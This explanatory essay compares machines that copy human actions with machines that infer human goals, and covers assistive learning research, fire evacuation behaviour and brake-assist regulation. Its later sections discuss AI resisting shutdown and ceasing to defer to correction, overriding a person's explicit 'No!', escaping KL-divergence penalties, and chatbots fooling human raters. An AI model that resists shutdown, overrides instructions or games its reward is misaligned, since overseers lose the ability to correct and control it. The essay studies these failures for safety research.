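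Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Unassisted players crashed often, and they played as though they underestimated gravity. The machine found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. With its help, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less.

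Players felt that the game did more of what they meant when the machine helped by overriding the buttons they pressed. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 without help to 5.25 with it. Their agreement that it carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The first stage depends on knowing the goals, and preferably on seeing many different tasks. With only one task, anything a person does fits the assumption that they believe every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues found that inferring beliefs was usually too difficult when the goals were unknown. In a simulated maze, a method that learned the physics and the goals together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

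The method also can't help a trapped person who pushes despite knowing it is hopeless. They expect the weight to stay where it is, so the machine would match their expectation by leaving it there.

### Plans that run into a dead end

People also fail because they haven't thought far enough ahead, as when the trapped person overlooks the steel bar that could serve as a lever. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that allows for this by modeling a person as someone who looks ahead a limited number of steps, acts on the most promising partial plan they have found, and then plans again. How far they look ahead varies at random each time.

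One test is a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, where each key opens only one door. In one run, a character wants the blue gem, which lies behind two locked doors. It should have collected two other keys first, but it uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. Some earlier programs assumed that people only pursue goals they can still reach, so they couldn't explain a run like this. The new program infers that the character wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner with that goal would use the key on that door.

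The researchers also asked eight people to judge the character's goal at regular points in ten runs, six of which involved failure or inefficient play. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement. The correlation was only 0.51 for a standard method based on the noisy-choice rule, even though the researchers had given it access to the runs in advance. The standard method did badly when the character turned back to fetch a key it had missed. Under the noisy-choice rule, turning back is a random slip that any goal could explain, but to a human observer the character seems to have just realised its mistake.

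Eight people is a small sample, and the program only had to choose from a short list of goals, three in the maze and at most 20 in any test, whereas real wishes don't come in lists. But the program would handle the overlooked lever well, because someone who wants to get out but looks only one step ahead will push at the object in the doorway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that machines will come to understand how people routinely fail to reach their goals, and won't take failure as a sign that people never had those goals.

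### Training on what the teacher meant

All these methods estimate a goal or a belief and then act on it. Another approach keeps behavioural cloning and corrects the recordings. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that a teacher has one consistent way of doing the task in mind, and that each recorded action is the intended one plus an error:

$$a = a^* + \epsilon$$

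Ordinary behavioural cloning reproduces the teacher's errors along with everything else. Counter-BC instead treats any action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one as something the teacher may have meant. It then looks for a policy that stays within that distance of the recorded actions and is as definite as possible about what to do in each situation. Where the recorded actions jump about from one moment to the next, the policy tends to run smoothly through the middle of them.

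Twenty people each spent two minutes using a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than robots trained on the same data with ordinary cloning or with two other methods meant for imperfect teachers. In simulations, Counter-BC beat ordinary cloning by 10% at driving through an intersection, 39% at balancing a pole and 21% at putting a can in a bin. It took about five times as long to train.

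The designer has to choose the radius. With a radius of zero, Counter-BC is ordinary cloning. If the radius is too large, the policy becomes simpler than the one the teacher intended, and performance can fall below that of ordinary cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling the actions so that the largest has size 1, then using a radius from 0.2 for skilled teachers to 0.5 for poor ones.

On that scale, the machine's full strength of 3,000 newtons is 1, the person's push is 0.1, and the 1,200-newton push that would free them is 0.4. The rescue is 0.3 away from the person's push, so it falls inside the circle with the radius of 0.4 that the researchers normally used. Doing nothing also falls inside, at a distance of 0.1. The method scores any definite action inside the circle equally well, so it doesn't favor the rescue over doing nothing. This still improves on ordinary cloning, which scored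 the rescue as nine times worse than doing nothing.

Counter-BC corrects for unsteadiness, but the trapped person lacks strength, so their pushes don't scatter around the one they would like to make. A clumsy hockey player misses sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, so a robot can find the intended stroke between them. The trapped person pushes with 300 newtons every time because they can't push any harder, and the recordings contain no variation that would point towards 1,200.

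Sagheb and Losey also assume that all the teachers have the same goal. They write that if the teachers had different goals, the method would probably converge on one and ignore the rest.

### From one wish to others

A machine that correctly infers that the person wants the weight moved also needs to identify why. Otherwise, it may ignore the second exit behind the cupboard.

De Font-Reaulx (*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, 2025) argues that research on learning human values has neglected this question. People care about far more things than they will ever have a chance to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things that nearly everybody values, such as staying healthy, rather than from watching the cousin avoid scorpions.

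On this view, most wants get their value from other wants. In his main example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu. A machine that learns only from behaviour might infer that she enjoys vaccination for its own sake, much as the machine in the fire example inferred that the person enjoyed pushing. A machine that had learned her reason could predict how she would feel about other ways of avoiding the flu.

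He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome $o$. If missing out on a further outcome $x$ counts as zero, it comes to

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_x V(x)\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]$$

The term $r(o)$ is whatever value the outcome has for its own sake. The rest of the outcome's value comes from how it changes the chances of other things the person values.

In the fire, nobody cares about the position of the weight for its own sake, so $r(o)$ is zero. If escape is worth 10, and moving the weight raises the chance of escape from zero to 90%, then moving the weight is worth 9. Opening the exit behind the cupboard raises the chance by the same amount, so it is also worth 9, even though the person has never looked at the cupboard. Once that exit is open, moving the weight no longer improves the person's chances, so its value drops to zero and the machine can stop. Bringing down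 the ceiling to clear the doorway would be worth nothing from the start, because the ceiling would fall on the person.

De Font-Reaulx proposes this but reports no experiments. He uses the person's own probabilities in the formula because he wants to describe what they value. But the trapped person doesn't know about the second exit, so by their own beliefs, moving the cupboard would achieve nothing. To find the exit, the machine has to take the value of escape from the person and the facts about the building from the floor plan. The method used in Lunar Lander similarly interprets the player's actions using the player's own beliefs about the physics, then fires the thrusters according to the real physics.

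He doesn't think a machine should always replace a person's beliefs with better ones. He asks whether it should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly believe it will hardly affect their health, and he leaves the question open. If the machine tells the trapped person about the door behind the cupboard, they will go and look. But a smoker who hears the medical evidence may not believe it, and the machine then has to decide whether to help them smoke.

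## Why the failure shows in emergencies

An action copier could work beside someone for years without anybody noticing its flaw. People usually get what they try for. They push a door and it opens. A machine that copies the push gets the same result, even though it takes no account of what the person wanted.

Suppose the person goes through ten doors a day for ten years, or 36,500 doors, and each opens with a push of 30 newtons. An action copier pushes each door with 30 newtons, and so does a goal-inferring helper, because that is what the doors need. If the copier fails only at the exit blocked by the weight, it succeeds 99.997% of the time. An engineer comparing the two machines on an ordinary day would find no difference, and would probably keep the copier because it is simpler.

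The difference between the two machines shows in emergencies for four reasons. People in danger may need something beyond their strength or knowledge, whereas in daily life they mostly avoid tasks they can't do. Emergencies are also rare, so a machine has few demonstrations to learn from. Fear, smoke and surprise change how people act. And there may be no time to try again after a mistake.

Behavioural cloning minimises the average error over all recorded moments, so even large errors can have little effect on training if they are rare. Suppose a machine trains on a million recorded moments, and in ten of them a trapped person pushes with 300 newtons. If the machine learns to apply no force in those ten moments, its squared error in each is 90,000, but this adds only 0.9 to the average. An error of one newton in every moment would add 1. A machine that does nothing in the fire would therefore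 score better than one that pushes correctly in the fire but is off by one newton in ordinary moments, such as opening doors.

Engineers can correct for the rarity of emergencies by giving them more weight. But a machine that perfectly copied people in fires would also copy the many things they do that don't help them.

### What people do in fires

The evacuation of the World Trade Center in New York on September 11, 2001 began much more slowly than the stampedes for the exits that films show in burning buildings. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) investigated it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*. They interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, about 400 from each tower, chosen at random from lists of people with entry badges. They also held 225 longer interviews in person and ran six focus groups.

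In the north tower of the World Trade Center, which the first plane hit, the median survivor on the lower floors took three minutes to start leaving. On floors 77 to 91, just below the impact, where the damage was worst, the median was five minutes. Two-thirds of the survivors had taken part in a fire drill in the year before the attack. The best predictors of delay were the floor a person was on, whether they had come across smoke or damage, and whether they had looked for more information.

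The interviews should give a fair picture of the north tower's lower floors, even though they leave out the dead, who may have behaved differently. Nearly all of those who died in that tower had been on floor 92 or above, where the plane had destroyed every stairwell. Averill and colleagues estimate that 107 of the roughly 1,500 occupants who died there were lower down.

That picture doesn't fit the popular belief in mass panic. Help from co-workers was among the aids to escape that survivors mentioned most often, along with help from rescuers and glowing markings in the stairwells.

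If someone on the 80th floor went from desk to desk asking what had happened, an action copier would have done the same. The person needed the answers to decide whether to leave, but the copier would have done nothing with them. A helper that inferred the person's goal could have looked for a faster way to find out, such as contacting the lobby. Staff there repeatedly ordered an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but damaged equipment kept the announcements from reaching the occupants.

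People in the World Trade Center's south tower had 16 minutes between the two impacts, and more than 90% of the survivors began to leave in that time. At about nine o'clock, an announcement told people to return to their offices. A helper that copied someone who obeyed would have gone back too. A helper that inferred the person's goal might have done no better, because it could have known that the person wanted to be safe without knowing that a second plane was coming.

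People also tend to leave by a route they know. Jonathan Sime, in *Movement Toward the Familiar* (1985), studied the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man and found that people headed for familiar places and companions. A copier that learned from years of ordinary departures would do the same, since hardly anyone uses a fire exit on an ordinary day. The trapped person may be pushing at the weight partly because it blocks the door they came in through.

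Some people don't move at all in an emergency. The psychologist John Leach argued in *Why People "Freeze" in an Emergency* (2004) that people without a practised response must work one out, and a disaster may not give them enough time. An imitator next to a frozen person does nothing, as it would next to someone who lies on the floor because pushing the weight is hopeless.

Stillness can even be a sign that someone is about to act. Rösler and Gamer (2019), in *Freezing of gaze during action preparation under threat imminence*, exposed 50 young adults to something unpleasant that they could sometimes avoid. When they could avoid it, their hearts slowed and their eyes moved less, and these changes predicted how fast they responded. *Freeze for action*, a review of research on animals and people, describes a shooting game in which players faced the threat of an electric shock. Players froze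 more when they had a gun and could prevent the shock than when they were unarmed and could not.

These experiments used brief threats in a laboratory, and a person who stands motionless in a smoke-filled corridor may be in a different state. Even so, a machine that treats stillness as a wish to stay put would be wrong about many of the participants while they were preparing to escape.

### Emergency brake assist

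Drivers in danger often press the brake pedal too weakly, especially at first, and carmakers have sold a remedy since 1996. An ordinary brake works much like the exoskeleton with its fixed gain. Braking force rises roughly in proportion to the force on the pedal until the brakes reach their limit. In *Technical Assistance and Economic Analysis in the Field of Legislation*, a report for the European Commission, Dodd and Knight (2007) found that one test car needed 135 newtons on the pedal for full braking. That is less than half of the trapped person's push, but many drivers don't reach full braking when they need it.

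Brake assist relies on how fast the driver presses the pedal. Dodd and Knight cite a 1998 study by Hara and colleagues, who found that drivers move the pedal faster in emergencies than in normal braking. Drivers who never reached full braking moved it just as fast at the start as drivers who did. The speed therefore shows that the driver wants to stop, even when the force is too weak to stop the car.

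The rule that follows is short. Write $F$ for the force on the pedal, $v$ for the speed at which it moves and $v^*$ for a threshold that the designer chooses. The car then slows at the rate

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\max} & \text{if } v > v^* \\ kF & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the ordinary proportion between force and braking, and $a_{\max}$ is the most the brakes can do. In the version that Dodd and Knight simulated, full braking lasts until the driver releases the pedal. Other systems use force as the trigger, so that once the driver passes a certain force, each further newton counts for more. Those systems do nothing for someone who never presses hard enough to reach that force. Many newer systems combine several measurements.

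The threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, the car brakes violently when the driver only wanted to slow down, and if it is too high, the system never helps. In one car, Perron and colleagues (2001) found that the vast majority of emergency presses were faster than 300 millimetres per second and most ordinary ones were slower. But pedals differ, and the thresholds that manufacturers gave Dodd and Knight ranged from 90 to 620 millimetres per second. Nearly one in ten ordinary presses would still have exceeded the threshold Dodd and Knight chose in the simulator. Some systems reduce false activations by requiring a much faster press when the car is barely moving.

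Experienced drivers may object even when the emergency is real. In *Development of the Brake Assist System*, Yoshida, Sugitani and colleagues report that constant full braking helped drivers who couldn't press the pedal hard enough, but made some experienced drivers uncomfortable because it might differ from what they intended. The version the researchers developed for Toyota gave the driver more control.

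### Whether brake assist works

Dodd and Knight tested brake assist on 34 people in a driving simulator. Each drove the same rural route three times, with five emergencies per trip, such as a pedestrian stepping out or the car in front stopping suddenly. The last column of the table shows the calculated braking distance from 80 km/h, assuming the car brakes steadily at the average rate.

| System | Average deceleration | Time to reach 90% of peak braking | Stopping distance |
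|---|---|---|---|
| No assist | 7.54 m/s² | 0.93 s | 32.7 m |
| Triggered by force | 7.89 m/s² | 0.79 s | 31.3 m |
| Triggered by speed | 8.88 m/s² | 0.60 s | 27.8 m |

The speed-triggered system saves about five metres, roughly the length of a car. Peak braking was the same in all three conditions because brake assist doesn't make the brakes stronger. It uses braking force the car already had, just as the machine in the fire could use the rest of its 3,000 newtons. It also made the drivers' results much more alike, because a weak press now produced the same braking as a strong one.

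The force-triggered system might have done better if it had worked as planned. Dodd and Knight wanted it to cut the extra pedal force needed for full braking by 40%, but the reduction in the simulator was only 18%. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the feeling of slowing down, which drivers on a real road would use to judge how hard to press. Dodd and Knight also cite an earlier estimate that brake assist would prevent about 5% of serious and fatal injuries to pedestrians.

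A test with real cars was less encouraging. Fitch, Blanco and colleagues (2010), in *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems*, had 64 people drive a Mercedes or a Volvo along a closed track at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), then surprised them with an inflatable barricade across the road. Only 11 drivers stopped, and none of them triggered brake assist. When the drivers braked for the barricade again, expecting it this time, three triggered the system. After the researchers showed them how to brake hard, 18 triggered it.

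For 13 of those 18, the researchers could compare stops with the system on and off. Stops averaged 44 centimetres shorter with it on, which could easily have been chance, although two drivers stopped more than three metres shorter.

The researchers also used a mechanical device to press the Mercedes's pedal. When it pressed just hard and fast enough to trigger brake assist, the car stopped 6.2 metres sooner than with the system off. When it pressed as hard as it could, the system saved only three centimetres. Brake assist therefore helps most when a driver presses quickly but fairly weakly. It didn't help the surprised drivers because they didn't press the way it required. They presumably wanted to stop as much as anyone, but the car had no evidence of that except how they moved their feet.

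A similar rule would save the person in the original story if the machine copied ordinary pushes and switched to full strength whenever it detected a sudden, violent one. This crude rule works in a car because the designers know what a brake pedal is for, and the driver can cancel the braking by letting go. But a violent push at the weight could also be an attempt to hold it in place, and once the machine had shoved it aside, letting go wouldn't put it back.

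### What the law requires of brakes

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Proposal for Supplement 9 to Regulation No. 13-H* (2009) set out a test for brake assist, which it defined as a system that "deduces an emergency braking event from a characteristic of the driver's brake ...". The definition now appears almost word for word in UN Regulation 139 (published in Spanish in the BOE, Spain's official gazette), which took effect on January 22, 2017. The United Nations (2016) lists 50 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The regulation doesn't require carmakers to fit brake assist. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R139* (2019) records a unanimous vote to clarify that it only sets requirements for cars that have the system.

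In the 2009 draft, the test for systems triggered by pedal speed starts at 100 km/h. The driver stamps on the pedal, then eases off to between 50% and 70% of the force normally needed for full braking. From 0.8 seconds after the start of the press until the car has slowed to 15 km/h, its braking must average at least 85% of full braking. A brake that copied the driver's action would ease off in proportion, to roughly 50% to 70%, and fail the test.

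The draft lets each manufacturer specify the kind of press that triggers its system. Dodd and Knight describe an earlier dispute about this freedom. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a manufacturer could set the threshold so low that the system kept activating in normal driving, or so high that it never activated. The European Commission then proposed limits on the threshold, but the carmakers' association replied that the right threshold depends on how each car's pedal feels and moves. Under the draft, officials check that the system activates as the manufacturer says it will and then measure how hard the car brakes, but they don't measure how often the system recognises a real driver's emergency.

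Brake assist also does nothing until the driver presses the pedal. Fitch and colleagues calculate that a car at 45 miles per hour covers 30 metres in the second and a half a driver may take to react. Automatic emergency braking avoids this delay because it monitors the road with sensors and can brake even if the driver does nothing. Its designers assume that people don't want to hit things, so the system doesn't need to infer a wish from how the driver presses the pedal.

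*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that 20 carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary 2016 pledge. They agreed to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of the vehicles they sell in the United States, up to a weight rating of 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms). A system can meet the pledge's modest standard by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour.

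The federal standard, not yet in force, is far stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Major carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but on November 24, 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed giving them until September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems still have trouble at high speeds and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on how often cars brake when they shouldn't.

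### Small errors that grow

In daily life people correct their mistakes as they go. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road steers back. A machine trained by behavioural cloning may be unable to do this, because good drivers rarely drift far and so leave few recordings of how to recover. Its mistakes therefore lead to further mistakes. Engineers call this compounding error and have known about it since the first experiments with self-driving cars in the 1980s.

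The standard estimate of the damage, which grows with the square of the number of steps, takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and on each step the machine has a small chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake while it is still in familiar situations. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs $T$ wrong steps, one at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

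$$\epsilon\,\big[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big] = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

A machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps would average 0.1 wrong steps if it could recover at once. In the worst case, where every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it would average about 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first average and roughly quadruples the second.

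This derivation treats each action as right or wrong, which suits a chess move better than a steering angle or a push. A machine that must choose an exact force is nearly always off by a little. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some tasks of this kind, a cloned policy's errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error of one millimetre that grew by 20% at each step would exceed nine metres after 50 steps. The proof concerns the hardest tasks, and small errors matter less in many real ones.

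*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this proof as definitive evidence that a better learning procedure alone can't solve the problem, and proposes two other changes. In action chunking, the robot commits to several actions in a row before it uses its sensors to choose again, so a small error has fewer chances to affect the next choice. In exploratory data collection, engineers disturb the demonstrator slightly so the recordings include recoveries from small mistakes.

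Recoveries are harder to record in emergencies. Engineers can knock a robot arm off course repeatedly, but they can't trap people in burning buildings, and people may behave differently in a drill than in a real fire. A machine that copied Fitch and colleagues' drivers after their lesson would probably brake harder than one that copied them at the surprise barricade, but after the lesson the drivers knew they were about to stop.

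## What is risked when a machine acts on inferred wishes

In the burning building, a machine that copies the person's actions leaves them no worse off than if it were absent. A helper that infers their goal can save their life, but if it misinterprets why the person is pushing, it may apply 3,000 newtons toward the wrong goal. Choosing between the two machines means weighing the rescues the copier misses against the harm the helper might do.

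### The safety case for imitation

The case for the copier rests on Christiano's remark that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to human extinction, the worst thing an AI could cause. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who had it would let everyone die. A machine that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator, which is likely to be a good one, probably wouldn't do both.

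Most of their paper answers objections, including one about simplicity that they trace to Krueger. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a shorter description than "achieve it the way a human would", so if some recorded actions fit both, a learning machine may settle on the shorter one. The best way to achieve almost any goal might begin with taking control of everybody's resources.

Pushing a door with the 30 newtons it needs is both what people do and the best way to get through, so it could fit a description of people as ordinary humans or as perfect planners. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a theory in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few would be strangely cumbersome. They add that no human has ever behaved optimally in the alarming sense of first taking over the world to make sure of success.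 Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is easy to tell apart from an agent that would do that.

The trapped person would be better off if Krueger's objection were right, because a machine that had learned "get people through doorways" from ordinary doors would push the weight with 1,200 newtons. But a faithful imitator has also seen people strain at a wardrobe and give up, so it pushes with 300 newtons.

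Nobody has taken total control of humanity, but nobody has had the means to, so history is weak evidence about a machine that does what a person would do if they had its powers. History is better evidence about a machine that copies people only within ordinary human abilities, but that machine wouldn't help someone lift a weight too heavy for them.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2022) proves a more formal guarantee. Its imitator starts with no knowledge and can ask a demonstrator what to do, but asks less and less often. If an event would be unlikely when the demonstrator acts the whole time, the theorem limits how likely it is when the imitator acts instead. This limit applies to good events as well as disasters. If the demonstrator is the trapped person, pushing with only their own strength, the exit opening is one of those unlikely events.

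On Arbital, Christiano doubts that the guarantee holds for imperfect copies, such as the robot that drops its blocks because it can't stack them in 3 seconds. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't require an exact copy, and a robot that drops every block imitates badly but isn't dangerous. However, their argument depends on imitation errors staying small in the ways that matter, and the robot shows that a machine can score well as a copy while getting the most important thing wrong.

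The guarantee weakens further when engineers combine an imitator with a goal. A common method of training language models rewards the machine for results and penalises it for straying, as measured by KL divergence, from a model that predicts human behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced machine.

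Suppose a machine is penalized for taking actions that a trusted person would be unlikely to take. If the person would never take a certain action, a penalty based on their actual behavior would be infinite. But the machine's penalty is based on a prediction of that behavior, and a sensible predictor rules out almost nothing in an unfamiliar situation. If it gives the action a 1 in 1,000 chance, the penalty for taking it is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

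One reader commented on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the safety plan seems to work until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. For example, the person trapped in the burning building wants a rescue they can't carry out themselves.

### A door that should stay shut

In a slightly different fire, copying the person would work better than acting on their inferred wishes. The person is leaning with all their strength on a door that has stuck in its frame, trying to keep out the flames on the other side. A helper that knows people in burning buildings usually want to leave might infer, with probability 0.7, that this person wants the door open.

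The helper can burst the door open, copy the lean or ask. Let an outcome in which the door stays as it is count as 0. Opening it gains 10 if the person wants it open and loses 50 if they want it shut, so on average it is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 50 = -8$$

Copying the lean is worth 0, because another 300 newtons won't burst the door and won't harm somebody who is holding it shut. The copier therefore does better than a helper that acts on its best guess, even though that guess is probably right.

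Asking is better still. If a question costs 1 in lost time and the person answers truthfully, the helper opens the door only when they want it open:

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 - 1 = 6$$

The helper can keep leaning on the door while it waits for the answer.

As the fire spreads, delay does more harm. If $p$ is the chance that the person wants the door open and $c$ is the harm from the delay of asking, opening is worth $60p - 50$ and asking is worth $10p - c$. The table gives these values for four levels of $p$ and three levels of $c$.

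| Chance they want it open | Open at once | Copy the lean | Ask, if delay costs 1 | Ask, if delay costs 4 | Ask, if delay costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −8 | 0 | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 0 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 0 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Opening the door is better than copying the person only if the helper is more than five-sixths sure that opening it is right, because a mistake loses five times as much as a success gains. A helper that is 70% sure should therefore never open the door on its own judgement. It should ask if the loss from delay is less than 7, and copy otherwise. A helper that is 95% sure should ask if that loss is 1, but open the door at once if it is 4.

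In the original story, the helper was about 98% sure the person wanted to get out. With these stakes, if the penalty for asking is greater than 1, the helper should move the weight without asking.

### A device that knows only one thing

The helper at the door at least knew what harm a mistake would do. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a device that pursues a result without that knowledge. In his example, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. You have an Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The device produces that result when the gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky.

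The device only discards some futures more often than others; it doesn't plan the explosion. Suppose that a rescuer has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 50 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 200 metres. If the device resets time after 99.999% of the rescues but only half of the explosions, the chance of a rescue that isn't reset is 1 in a million, and the chance of an explosion that isn't reset is 1 in 20,000. The explosion, which was 1,000 times less likely than the rescue, is now 50 times more likely.

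Forbidding explosions doesn't help much. In Yudkowsky's next version, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Her child wanted her alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified, but the device was set only to increase her distance from the building. A human rescuer wouldn't consider blowing up the building, so a machine that copied one wouldn't do it.

Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 to correct a misreading. His point is how much information a goal has to contain before it is safe to pursue, not whether an AI could understand or predict human values. The device in the story isn't an AI. A machine could predict that you would hate the explosion and still cause it, if its goal were only to increase the distance.

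The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it strongly avoids futures in which you press it. As you start to reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you, because a future in which you can't press the button scores as well as one in which you have nothing to regret.

### How an assistance game works

An off button works better if the machine has a reason to consider why somebody presses it. An assistance game tries to provide that reason by giving the machine the person's goal without telling it what the goal is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines such games, and the definition applies to the stuck door as follows.

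1. The game begins with a situation and a goal, written $\theta$. Here $\theta$ is either "open" or "shut".
2. The person knows $\theta$. The machine knows only how likely each possibility is.
3. The person and the machine both act. The machine sees what the person does and can use it as evidence about $\theta$.
4. Both receive the same score, $R$, which depends on the situation, on what each of them did and on $\theta$.
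5. The situation changes, and they act again.

The pair do well if they maximise the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big]$$

where $R_1$ is the score at the first step, $R_2$ the score at the second, and so on up to the last step, $T$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count.

In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on the person's real goal, $\theta$, and not on how pleased they seem. Chatbots, by contrast, are usually trained on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by fooling the rater. A machine in an assistance game gains nothing by persuading the person that they wanted a burning corridor. Asking what they want may help it a lot, because a better estimate of $\theta$ improves everything it does afterwards.

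The same reasoning can make the machine accept being stopped. Let $U$ be the value to the person of something the machine proposes to do, with 0 for doing nothing. If the machine simply chooses for itself, it can expect the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. If it announces the plan and lets the person veto it, it can expect more, or at least no less:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

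For the door, the left side is 7 and the right side is 0. The inequality assumes that the person knows what the plan is worth to them, answers correctly and loses nothing by being asked.

### When the machine stops listening

If the machine is certain of the person's wishes, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Asking then has no value, so if it causes even the smallest delay, acting at once is better. This does no harm if the machine is right.

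A helper can also override a person without being certain what they want. Suppose it is 99% sure that the person wants the door open, and it assumes that frightened people give the wrong answer one time in ten. The person shouts "No!" The helper is still 92% sure, which makes opening the door worth 5, so it opens the door. Given its assumptions, this is the best decision. But if the person shouted because there is a fire behind the door, they die despite having given a clear and correct instruction.

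Repeated tasks can also give a machine a reason to stay on when told to shut down. Suppose the person rejects its first proposal and orders a shutdown, but 99 more rounds remain in which it might find a better one. Shutting down scores 0 from then on, while staying on lets the machine keep learning. A designer can fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", so that the machine can infer from a shutdown order that the person has no use for any of its other proposals.

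*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains a deeper objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. MIRI directs the objection at the research group of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has championed assistance games. In the essay's example, a machine has somehow come to believe that people want the universe full of paperclips, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, it resists, finds out that their favourite colour is red, and makes red paperclips.

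Suppose the machine in the burning building has a list of possible wishes that includes "leave by the left door" and "leave by the right door", but not "keep both doors shut", which is what the person wants. When the person shouts at it to stop, it has a reason to pause, because it may have chosen the wrong door. It can then watch which door they keep looking at, and open that one. Once it is sure which door they want, it no longer has that reason to pause, even if they shout again.

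Russell replied that a properly designed machine would never start with such a narrow list. If its final idea of human wishes were wrong by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop listening once further information was no longer worth the effort of getting it, even if the machine was still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to state would, by that point, have settled on something far from what they value.

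The essay concludes that the central question in the dispute is whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nothing can correct. For a stuck door, a designer can list the plausible wishes, so Russell's condition is easy to meet. Nobody can write such a list for everything people care about, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a machine can't discover what the list left out just by watching people.

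### An assistance game in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in very simple settings, often with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the person's plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

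An assistant trained by a standard trial-and-error method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicts what a builder will do next and does it when confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other starts from the same predictor, then trains on recordings of an expert human helper. The table gives averages over 1,000 houses built with a simulated person.

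| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the person placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen real people then built houses with different assistants and rated each for helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated the expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and they broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

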